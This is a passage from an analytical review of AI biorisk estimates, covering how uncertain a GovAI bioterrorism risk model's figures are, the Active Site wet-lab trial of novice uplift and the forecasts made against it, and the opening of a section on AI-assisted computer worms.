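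The evidence ratings do not match the widths of the intervals. The evidence on deaths is rated "high" because there is a large literature on natural pandemics, but the interval spans a factor of 100, while the interval for escalation, where the evidence is rated "low", spans a factor of only 4. Righetti gets the 20% for escalation by multiplying three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) and rounding the result up from 16%. On the first judgement, answers clustered at opposite extremes in an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records, described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Righetti gave that survey little weight here and relied mostly on private conversations with experts. An interval of 10% to 40% seems narrow for a question on which experts are so divided.

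The interval for the PhDs' laboratory success, 5% to 50%, may also be too narrow. Righetti found only one explicit estimate in the literature, from a panel of 12 experts. It was 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals, which is entirely above Righetti's interval. The 2025 survey implied 11%, and Righetti chose an estimate between the panel's and the survey's, much closer to the survey's.

Other researchers have since tried to derive common thresholds for AI companies from models of expected harm (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). They gave illustrative figures for cyberattacks but none for biological risk, because they judged the public evidence too thin to support a threshold.

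### An uncertainty budget for the PhD group

Righetti publishes the intervals but not the uncertainty shares, so the shares below are calculated from the intervals by the log-variance method, assuming every factor is lognormal and independent. People and laboratory success appear as one factor because Righetti gives an interval for their product, the number of PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory.

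| Factor, biology PhDs | 90% interval | Ratio of top to bottom | Uncertainty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed in the laboratory | 4,000 to 100,000 | 25 | 19% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Intent, per million per year | 0.03 to 3 | 100 | 38% |
| Escalation | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 | 38% |
| **Deaths per year from this group** | | **about 1,700** | **100%** |

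This agrees with Righetti's statement that the wide intervals in the results come mainly from uncertainty about radicalisation among the PhDs and about the most severe epidemics. In the recalculation, these two contribute about equally, and laboratory success, which is what AI companies test, contributes much less. About half of the 19% attributed to laboratory success actually comes from uncertainty about how many suitable PhDs there are.

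The lognormal assumption is only an approximation, since Righetti fitted beta distributions to the probabilities so that they could not exceed 100%. It seems good enough, because it implies that the upper end of the interval for the yearly chance of an attack by a PhD should be about 300 times the lower end, which matches the published interval of 0.02% to 6%.

The narrow factors matter much less than Touzet and colleagues suggest when they observe that high confidence in the total of a model like this requires very high confidence in each input. If researchers learned the PhDs' operational success exactly, the ratio for yearly deaths would fall only from 1,700 to 1,600. Learning the rate of intent exactly would lower it to 350.

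Outside researchers probably can't learn how many people intend to carry out an attack. Righetti expects intent to be harder to pin down than the other factors because foiled or abandoned plots often never enter public databases. Public records suggest about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, while some experts thought that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more. Laboratory success could be a better target for outside researchers, despite its smaller share of the error, because they can run trials on it.

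The 38% for deaths is less secure than the 38% for intent, because it is unclear what the interval from 0.1 to 10 million deaths describes. It runs from an outbreak like Ebola to one slightly smaller than COVID-19, so it seems to describe how much epidemics vary. An estimate of expected deaths already averages over that variation, so its interval should reflect only uncertainty about the average. The sources that Righetti compares mostly give averages between 0.4 and 4.5 million, depending on how they treat pandemics with over 100 million deaths. Using that range as the interval lowers the share for deaths to 15% and raises the share for intent to 53%.

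The published results also imply a narrower range for deaths per epidemic than the stated one, in which the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is 100. For the yearly probability of an epidemic, 0.02% to 1.4%, that ratio is 70. If the two factors are independent, multiplying them should give yearly deaths a ratio of about 500. The published interval for yearly deaths, 146 to 35,000, has a ratio of 240, which would fit a ratio of about 30 for deaths per epidemic.

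The mismatch is larger in a second scenario, in which AI also helps people identify a dangerous virus. Righetti raises deaths per epidemic to 10 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 100 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. The top of the interval for deaths per epidemic is 1,000 times the bottom, but for yearly deaths, with an interval from 4,000 to 985,000, it is only about 250 times the bottom. Multiplying by further independent, uncertain factors should widen the range, so the simulation must have treated deaths differently from the way the table describes.

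Finally, the three groups' errors are probably correlated. The published interval for the chance of an attack by anyone is 0.1% to 8%. Its upper end is 80 times its lower end, compared with 300 times for the PhDs alone. An interval narrows like this when a simulation draws the groups' values independently, because their errors partly cancel. But if Righetti has misjudged how attractive epidemics are to terrorists, the estimates for all three groups are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the groups were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 0.03% to 9%.

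### Means and medians

According to Righetti, about 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 bachelor's graduates and 49,000 others could make a virus and manage the operational side. These figures add up to 171,000, but the published total is 89,000.

The group figures are probably means and the total is probably a median, which would explain why the group figures don't add up to the total. A lognormal distribution with the PhDs' interval, 2,000 to 66,000, has a median of 11,500 and a mean of about 20,000, which is close to the published 22,000. The interval for the total is 23,000 to 405,000, and its midpoint on a log scale is 97,000, which is close to the published 89,000. Means can be added across groups, which generally isn't true of medians, so the mean of the total should be about 171,000.

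The model's inputs are also a mixture of medians and means, so a reader who multiplies the values in the summary table is combining the two. The value for intent is a median, because it is the midpoint of its interval on a log scale. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to the mean of a lognormal distribution with the stated interval, and the median of that distribution is 1 million.

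The most important case is the headline result. Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 deaths "expected" deaths, which suggests a mean, but 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. Weighing the cost of safeguards against the harm they would prevent requires the mean, which is much higher than the median for results this skewed. If we treat the two published intervals as lognormal, the means are about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year, so AI would add 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, that is about $440 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

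Righetti's instructions to the model's reviewers warned that most of the expected damage may come from unlikely extremes, and that a range that leaves them out can make the average several times too small.

### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Righetti models the two AI thresholds by changing five numbers. Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for bachelor's graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others. (The summary table has 0.1% as the baseline for others, twice the figure in the detailed estimates.) Intent doubles for the two groups without PhDs. Making these changes one after another with the published point values gives the following split, which is again a recalculation:

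| Cumulative change | Epidemic probability per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 1 |
| Laboratory success of bachelor's graduates rises to 11% | 0.44% | 2.9 |
| Laboratory success of PhDs rises to 40% | 0.55% | 3.7 |
| Laboratory success of others rises to 1% | 0.64% | 4.2 |
| Intent doubles for the two groups without PhDs | 1.05% | 7.0 |

Greater capability therefore multiplies the risk by 4.2, and the assumed rise in intent multiplies it by a further 1.65. The hypothetical trial would measure only the first of the five changes, which nearly triples the risk. The other four are Righetti's judgements about what would accompany it.

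The order of the changes matters here, unlike in SaferAI's attribution, because the model adds up the risk from three groups and intent rises in only two of them. If intent doubles first, while most of the risk still comes from PhDs, it multiplies the risk by only 1.26, and capability then multiplies it by 5.6. Averaging the two orders, as a Shapley value does, attributes about three quarters of the increase in probability to capability and a quarter to intent.

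Righetti doubles intent because more people may attempt an attack once they know that AI makes success much more likely. This is plausible, and SaferAI's models omit the corresponding link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. But no data support the factor of two, and three of the eleven reviewers questioned increasing intent at all. Without the increase, the probability would be 0.64% and the median number of deaths about 8,500 a year.

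The baseline value for intent matters even more. In the main text, the rate for bachelor's graduates is 0.03 per million per year, or 1 in 33 million. In an appendix, Righetti averages two methods and estimates a rate of 1 in a billion for people without expert training, with an interval from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The main-text figure is 30 times higher and lies outside that interval. If we use the appendix figure for both groups without PhDs, the baseline risk falls by only a quarter, but the sevenfold rise shrinks to 2.3-fold. About three quarters of the remaining increase comes from the PhDs, whose success Righetti assumed would double.

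The trial would also measure a different success rate from the one the model uses. It would give about 100 graduates three months, $100,000 and a financial reward for success. The model's figure for laboratory success is an average over everyone who spends at least a month on an attack, and Righetti estimates that only 32% of them would persist for three months. If AI raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for that 32% and not at all for the rest, the average would rise by about 3 points, to 4%. The first change in the table would then multiply the risk by 1.6 instead of 2.9.

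The true effect could also be larger. People who persist for a year might gain far more than 10 points, and AI could keep some people from giving up. Righetti acknowledges that AI would have to help people within three to six months to have a large effect, because few attackers would try for longer. But the scenario adds the trial's 10 points to the model's average without adjustment.

The trial would also be small. If it put half of the participants in each group, a success rate of 11% with AI would mean five or six people out of 50. A true rate from about 5% to 20% could plausibly produce that result. With all the other changes in place, that range would give an epidemic probability from 0.7% to 1.6%.

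### The operational factor

None of the five changes affects the chance of operational success, even though the second threshold is about operational planning. Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. At baseline, only 1% of bachelor's graduates can succeed in the laboratory. This group is probably unusually able and determined, so Righetti gives them a higher chance of operational success than the average graduate. Once AI raises the share to 11%, the group is less select, so its chance of operational success should fall. AI's help with planning should raise it again.

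This is a sensible way to treat the dependence between the two stages, but nothing shows that the effects are equal. Righetti estimates that an average novice would have about a 20% chance of operational success. If both groups without PhDs had their success rate fall to that level in the AI scenario, the epidemic probability would be about 0.9% instead of 1.05%. If AI's help raised their success rate to 50%, the probability would be 1.8%. The risk from an AI system that crossed only the laboratory threshold would also be lower than the headline figure, but the model does not estimate it separately.

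The summary table also has a labelling problem. It describes the operational row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", with values of 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups, but the detailed table gives similar values as success rates. They must be success rates, because Righetti multiplies the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory by about 67% to get 22,000. The accompanying text also says that PhDs should do better operationally than others.

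A reader who took the label literally would halve the PhDs' contribution to the baseline and nearly triple the other groups'. The total would rise by only about a tenth, so the reader would hardly notice the error. But they would estimate a 15-fold increase from AI instead of a sevenfold one, because AI mainly helps the groups whose operational success they had overstated. A reasonable-looking baseline therefore gives little assurance that the uplift estimate is right.

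For groups without PhDs, the operational success rate is 33% in the summary table, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the text. The first two could be the mean and median of one distribution, since a lognormal with the interval of 10% to 70% has a mean of 32% and a median of 26%, but the 50% does not fit. Using 26% both at baseline and with AI gives a 7.0-fold increase, while 33% gives 7.9-fold and 50% gives 9.8-fold. The 7.0-fold increase matches the published result, so 26% is probably the relevant value.

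### Changing one or two factors

Righetti also changed one factor at a time for bachelor's graduates, leaving everything else at baseline. Raising their laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising their intent to 1 per million, about 33 times the baseline, leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes pushes the median above 100,000.

This is because the model multiplies the number of people capable of an attack by the rate at which they attempt one. At baseline, about 50,000 bachelor's graduates could carry out an attack (20 million × 1% × 26%), and at 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make one about every 640 years. Ten times as many capable people would make one every 64 years. Raising intent 33-fold instead would lead to one every 19 years, and both changes together would lead to one about every two years.

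Righetti concludes that leaving out such interactions could lead to a large underestimate of the risk. That is true if intent responds to capability. The test cannot show that it does, because Righetti chose both increases, and the more extreme one puts intent above its 90% interval.

### The eleven reviewers

To check the model, Righetti recruited six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. They read a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates of every factor, and then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the product of their factors. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's reasoning. These are the median answers, with the median 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

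| Estimate | Baseline | With AI past both thresholds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic probability per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 7-fold |
| Same, all eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6-fold |
| Same, six specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 3-fold |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7-fold |
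| Same, all eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 4-fold |
| Same, six specialists | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 1.4-fold |

Righetti describes the reviewers' estimates as similar, if somewhat lower for some outputs. That is fair for the absolute numbers, given the wide intervals, but less fair for the effect of AI, which the model is meant to estimate. With AI, the specialists' median number of people able to make a virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a factor of less than 5, while Righetti's rose by a factor of 11.

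The specialists' medians are also hard to reconcile. The probability of an epidemic triples but deaths rise by only 40%, which would require the average epidemic to become less than half as deadly. Probably no specialist believes that. The medians for different questions come from different people, so they need not be consistent, as one person's answers would be.

The agreement on levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's figures and reasoning before giving their own. Participants in the larger 2025 survey answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. Their closest comparable answers were about 0.3% at baseline and 2% with AI, also a roughly sevenfold increase. But that survey supplied some of the inputs to Righetti's model, so it is not a fully independent check either.

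Taking the medians of the intervals' lower and upper bounds also hides disagreement. If three people give intervals of 1 to 3, 10 to 30 and 100 to 300, the median interval is 10 to 30, which does not reflect the hundredfold gap between the first and third. In Righetti's survey, some reviewers' 90% intervals for the same factor did not overlap, so at least one of them must have been wrong or have understood the question differently.

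The reviewers' comments suggest which parts of the model were hardest to use. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought the opposite. Five doubted that operational success was a useful factor, and one could not separate it from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Righetti had warned them that people who multiply estimates for many stages often get too low a figure because they forget to make each stage conditional on the earlier ones. One reviewer thought the process would compound any errors and admitted to losing track while working through it.

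## The Active Site laboratory trial and the forecasts tested against it

GovAI's bioterrorism model relies on a hypothetical trial of how much AI helps untrained people do virology. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a similar trial, and Righetti was one of its authors. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast them and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. We can check the forecasts for one stage against a measurement and see how much an error at that stage affected the final risk estimate.

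### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates in scientific subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no LLMs, and 77 to a group that could use both. The LLMs included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks without human guidance. Three "core" tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had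 made them.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the effect of LLMs was −1.4, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which excludes the 10-point rise that Righetti's model uses as its first threshold. (Active Site's tasks were simpler than the one in Righetti's hypothetical trial.)

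To choose the size of the trial, Hong and colleagues had run pilot simulations with an assumed success rate for each task. Comparing these assumptions with the results gives some idea of where they went wrong:

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with LLMs | Actual, internet only | Actual, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
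| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

For the internet group, the assumed success rate for growing cells was almost exactly right, but the rates for the other two tasks were more than three times too high. Those errors alone would have made the assumed rate for completing all three tasks about 11 times too high. It was only 2.9 times too high because the planners had also greatly underestimated the dependence between the tasks, though they had allowed for some. Multiplying the group's three actual rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks. Of the nine people who produced the virus, at least five had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. Some people were probably just better at laboratory work, and participants also had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus.

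Risk models built from separate trials of separate tasks can go wrong by multiplying the overall success rates for each task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. That is true only if each chance is conditional on completing the earlier tasks. A modeller who multiplied the overall rates would have underestimated the internet group's success by a factor of more than five. They would also have concluded that LLMs made success 1.6 times as likely, when counting the participants who completed all three tasks gives a ratio of 0.8.

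The assumed uplift was wrong mainly for one task. LLMs helped with growing cells slightly more than the planners had assumed, and the ratio for producing the virus was 1.5, as they had assumed. The planners had also expected LLMs to raise success at assembling DNA by almost half, but the LLM group did slightly worse than the internet group. This could be chance, since the interval for that task's ratio runs from 0.42 to 1.69. But the participants' conversations suggest it wasn't only chance, because the LLMs often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. People with LLMs requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

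### What 153 people could show

With five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed at least 13 (17%) for a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a doubling.

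The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves a little less trust than the planned one. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

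Hong and colleagues suggest that the result helps to ground policy discussions by making an uplift of more than 2.6-fold unlikely, but that limit applies to a single task. If LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. A real project would also involve obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks together, which the trial's participants did not have to do. The estimate for the three core tasks allows for dependence between them, but nobody has measured how the effect compounds over a whole project.

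The LLM group also showed signs of benefit short of full success. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, more people reached the step with LLMs than without. These 21 results largely repeat each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The LLM group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Measuring only who has finished after eight weeks misses most of this benefit, but the time saved might matter for an attacker who would otherwise give up.

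### The forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median forecasts of how many people would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
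| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the groups kept the same order in more than three quarters of the resampled datasets.

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, which is true of their forecasts of the success rates. But a risk model requires the uplift, and the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the estimate from the trial's statistical model. The superforecasters, who predicted both success rates best, implied a ratio of 2. In percentage points, the superforecasters' implied effect was slightly closer to the result, at 8 points against the virologists' 10. The best group to ask may therefore depend on whether the model requires a baseline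 or an uplift, though one trial with nine successes is too little evidence to be sure.

The median forecast for the LLM group was 5.2 times too high. We can split this error into two parts, because the forecast for the LLM group is the forecast for the internet group times the expected uplift:

27% / 5.2% = (12% / 6.6%) × (2.25 / 0.79) ≈ 1.8 × 2.9

On the log scale, about a third of the error came from the baseline and two thirds from the uplift. If we use the modelled uplift of 1.32 instead of the raw ratio, the total error shrinks to a factor of about 3, split about equally between the two.

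Chance could account for much of the error in the baseline forecast. Five of the 76 people in the baseline group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 2.8% to 14.5% for the true rate. That interval includes the forecast of 12%. For the LLM group, the interval is 2.0% to 12.6%, so the forecast of 27% was almost certainly too high, but it could have been anywhere from about two to thirteen times the true rate.

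### How far the error reached

The same forecasters estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

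A fivefold error at one stage thus moved the final estimate by a third. In a pure chain of multiplications, a fivefold correction to one stage would have reduced the risk to about 0.06%. Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the result divided by the change in the logarithm of the input:

ln(0.3 / 0.2) / ln(27 / 5.2) = 0.41 / 1.65 ≈ 0.25

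An elasticity of 1 would mean that the risk changes in proportion to the stage, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that the stage has no effect on the risk.

One explanation for the weak response is that outbreaks can come from laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists as well as from novices with LLMs. If the forecasters thought that 40% of the risk was proportional to novices' success and the rest was unrelated to it, a fivefold drop in success would lower the total by about a third. Another explanation is that the forecast was for 2028, when attackers will have much better AI than the trial's participants did. Forecasts of whether novices could reconstruct a complete virus, a stage much closer to the trial, fell by considerably more than forecasts of an outbreak.

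The fall of a third is an imprecise measure of the trial's influence. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, and three months of other news had passed. The 15 people with the most accurate forecasts of the trial had less reason to be surprised, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, proportionally more than the whole group's. With so few people this could easily be noise, but it suggests that something besides the surprise affected the answers.

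Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026. If 25% of the LLM group completed the core tasks while the internet group stayed at 5%, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is an elasticity of about 0.5, twice the one for the real revision. If 50% completed the tasks, the forecast was 1.3%. These forecasts lie almost on a straight line that starts at roughly 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of success. Forecasters therefore seemed to expect a risk of roughly 0.2% even if no novices could do the work.

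The forecasters' hypothetical answers don't fit well with their original ones. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, and the median risk estimate was 0.3%. When asked to imagine 25% succeeding, the forecasters more than doubled their risk estimates. They may have had good reasons. The hypothetical result has a lower baseline, so it implies more uplift, and a rise in success from 5% to 25% in a year would suggest that AI was improving very fast. A measured result also deserves more weight than one's own guess. But people who see several hypothetical results side by side may also feel they should give a different answer to each. A future trial would therefore probably change expert opinion less than the hypothetical answers suggest.

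The elasticity also changes how much a stage contributes to the uncertainty. For small changes, a stage with log variance σ² and elasticity *e* adds

e² × σ²

to the log variance of the result. With an elasticity of 0.5, a stage contributes a quarter of what it would in a pure product, and with 0.25 only a sixteenth. If forecasters' views of the wider risk are right, even a perfect trial of novices would remove little of the uncertainty about outbreaks.

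### The same generation of AI, tested on a computer

At about the time of the laboratory trial, another team tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet. This effect was much larger than the one in the laboratory trial. Better AI does not explain the difference, because many of the LLMs were the same, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

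Part of the gap is only a matter of units. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The two studies compare as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 156 hours over eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Success means | A physical result that passes a test | A correct answer or working code |
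| Without LLMs | 6.6% complete all core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| With LLMs | 5.2% complete all core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Uplift on a typical task | 1.4-fold (0.7 to 2.6) | About 3.5-fold (2.4 to 5.3) |

Applying the uplift from the computer-based study to laboratory work would have overestimated the laboratory uplift by a factor of about 2.5. If we treat the two uplift estimates as lognormal and independent, the 90% interval for this factor runs from 1.4 to 4.8. This factor is one of the few numerical estimates of extrapolation error, the gap between what a test measured and what a risk model needs. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also compares the two studies and suggests that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

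That is the natural reading, but the studies also differ in other ways, and time is probably an important one. People had an hour and a half for most of the desk problems, so an LLM that found the answer quickly was a big advantage. In the laboratory, the internet group had eight weeks to find the same information. If 60% of them eventually found correct instructions on their own, perfect advice could raise the success rate by at most two thirds, however much better the LLM was at answering questions.

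The participants also differed. Ten people without scientific backgrounds, some of whom had tested LLMs before, answered the questions in six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without LLMs, which controls for differences in ability but means most of the comparison depends on ten people. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and usually did one coding task each.

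The gain also varied between tasks. On one coding task about DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 with LLMs, although assembling DNA was the one laboratory task on which people with LLMs did worse. On the long virology problem, which was closest in subject to the laboratory trial, people with LLMs scored 0.53 and people without them scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone received the key scientific paper, which left less for an LLM to add. The instructions for that problem also omitted a section by mistake. Even so, the result suggests that the advantage on computer tasks came partly from finding information, and that it may disappear once people have the information.

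People also didn't get everything they could from the LLMs. On several question sets, the LLMs alone did better than novices using them. On a set about molecular biology methods, for example, LLMs alone scored 0.49 and assisted novices scored 0.25. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The knowledge a model shows on a test therefore helps in the laboratory only if the user gets the right advice out of the model and then carries it out correctly.

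### A threshold that arrived five years early

Experts had made a different mistake a few months earlier. In the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate was 1.5% if LLMs could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. The median respondent expected LLMs to reach that level only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested LLMs and found that o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

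The experts predicted a date for the test that was at least five years too late, while the forecasters in the later survey expected too much of LLMs in the laboratory. Because these errors point in opposite directions, they would partly cancel in a risk estimate that multiplied the chance of having such an AI system by the harm it would enable.

Taken at face value, the 2025 survey also implied that the risk had risen to 1.5% once o3 passed the test. But the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year, before they knew the laboratory results, gave a median of 0.3%. The later survey used a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. Still, the difference resembles the gap between the real and hypothetical trial results. People seem to expect an imagined capability to change the risk a lot, then change their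 estimates much less when it arrives. The forecasters may also have concluded from how quickly AI passed the test that the test measured less than they had thought.

The two surveys agree closely about a more direct measure of ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the 2025 survey, gives a median of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The later panel gave 1.3% if half of participants completed the core laboratory tasks. This is some evidence that experts have a stable view of how novice skill relates to outbreaks, but it doesn't show that the view is correct.

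The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with closed models, protection against jailbreaks (ways of tricking an AI system into answering harmful requests) and compulsory screening of DNA orders. That threefold reduction is larger than the change in the outbreak forecast after the trial. On these figures, a government would learn more about the risk by checking whether safeguards work than by refining the estimate of novice skill, at least if AI had already made novices that capable.

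### What a mid-2025 result can support now

The trial ended in August 2025, and leading AI models have improved greatly since then. How well the result applies to them depends on why the LLMs helped so little. Newer models could make a large difference if the LLMs' advice was wrong, but better advice might not change much if the main obstacle was manual skill that people learn only by practice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, supports the second explanation for at least part of the gap. The participants' conversations showed that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same kind of problem. The discount of 2.5 between desk and laboratory was therefore partly due to the limitations of mid-2025 models, and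 applying it to current models' test scores could underestimate the uplift.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on lack of laboratory experience as a protection. The trial gives them some support, since within eight weeks 55% of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a task that is supposed to depend heavily on practical know-how. The other two core tasks are better evidence for a barrier, because more than 80% of people failed each one, with or without LLMs.

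After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow progress. Their median forecast for the LLM group in a repeat trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, but it is a poor guide to how uncertain they should be. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would put the result outside 5% to 9% in nearly four out of ten trials of this size. A result above 7% in 2026 seems quite possible, given the evidence of better advice and the earlier failure to predict progress on tests.

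The internet group's 6.6% remains useful because it does not depend on which models were available. Experts had disagreed widely about how many novices could do such work unaided, and researchers can now compare the results of future trials with this figure. One of the trial's authors, in a post on its lessons published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), describes this baseline as one of the trial's main achievements. The author also argues that trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice at using AI, or with tools that other developers build around a model.

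None of this covers people who already have training, such as the biology PhDs who account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. METR expects trials with experts to be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

Improving written tests could also narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, because tests built from images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such a benchmark can measure whether an AI system interprets messy data correctly, but it does not test the novice who has to do the work.

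METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR accepts that this schedule only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. A repeat of the trial with 153 people would almost certainly detect the fivefold uplift in the forecasters' hypothetical case, but a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

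## GovAI's model of AI-assisted computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from the attacker. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, made files unreadable on hundreds of thousands of computers. WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, according to the paper. Both relied on exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and hackers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits", a rare kind that very few organisations can build and that lets a worm spread through widely used software without any action by the victims.

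Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI estimates how much more damage computer worms would do if AI made elite exploits easier to build. The estimate depends on a hypothetical test result, in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to build an elite exploit within three months. It also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that the model has no safeguards. Under these conditions, they find that expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the total risk directly, to check the structure of their risk model.

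### The model and the survey

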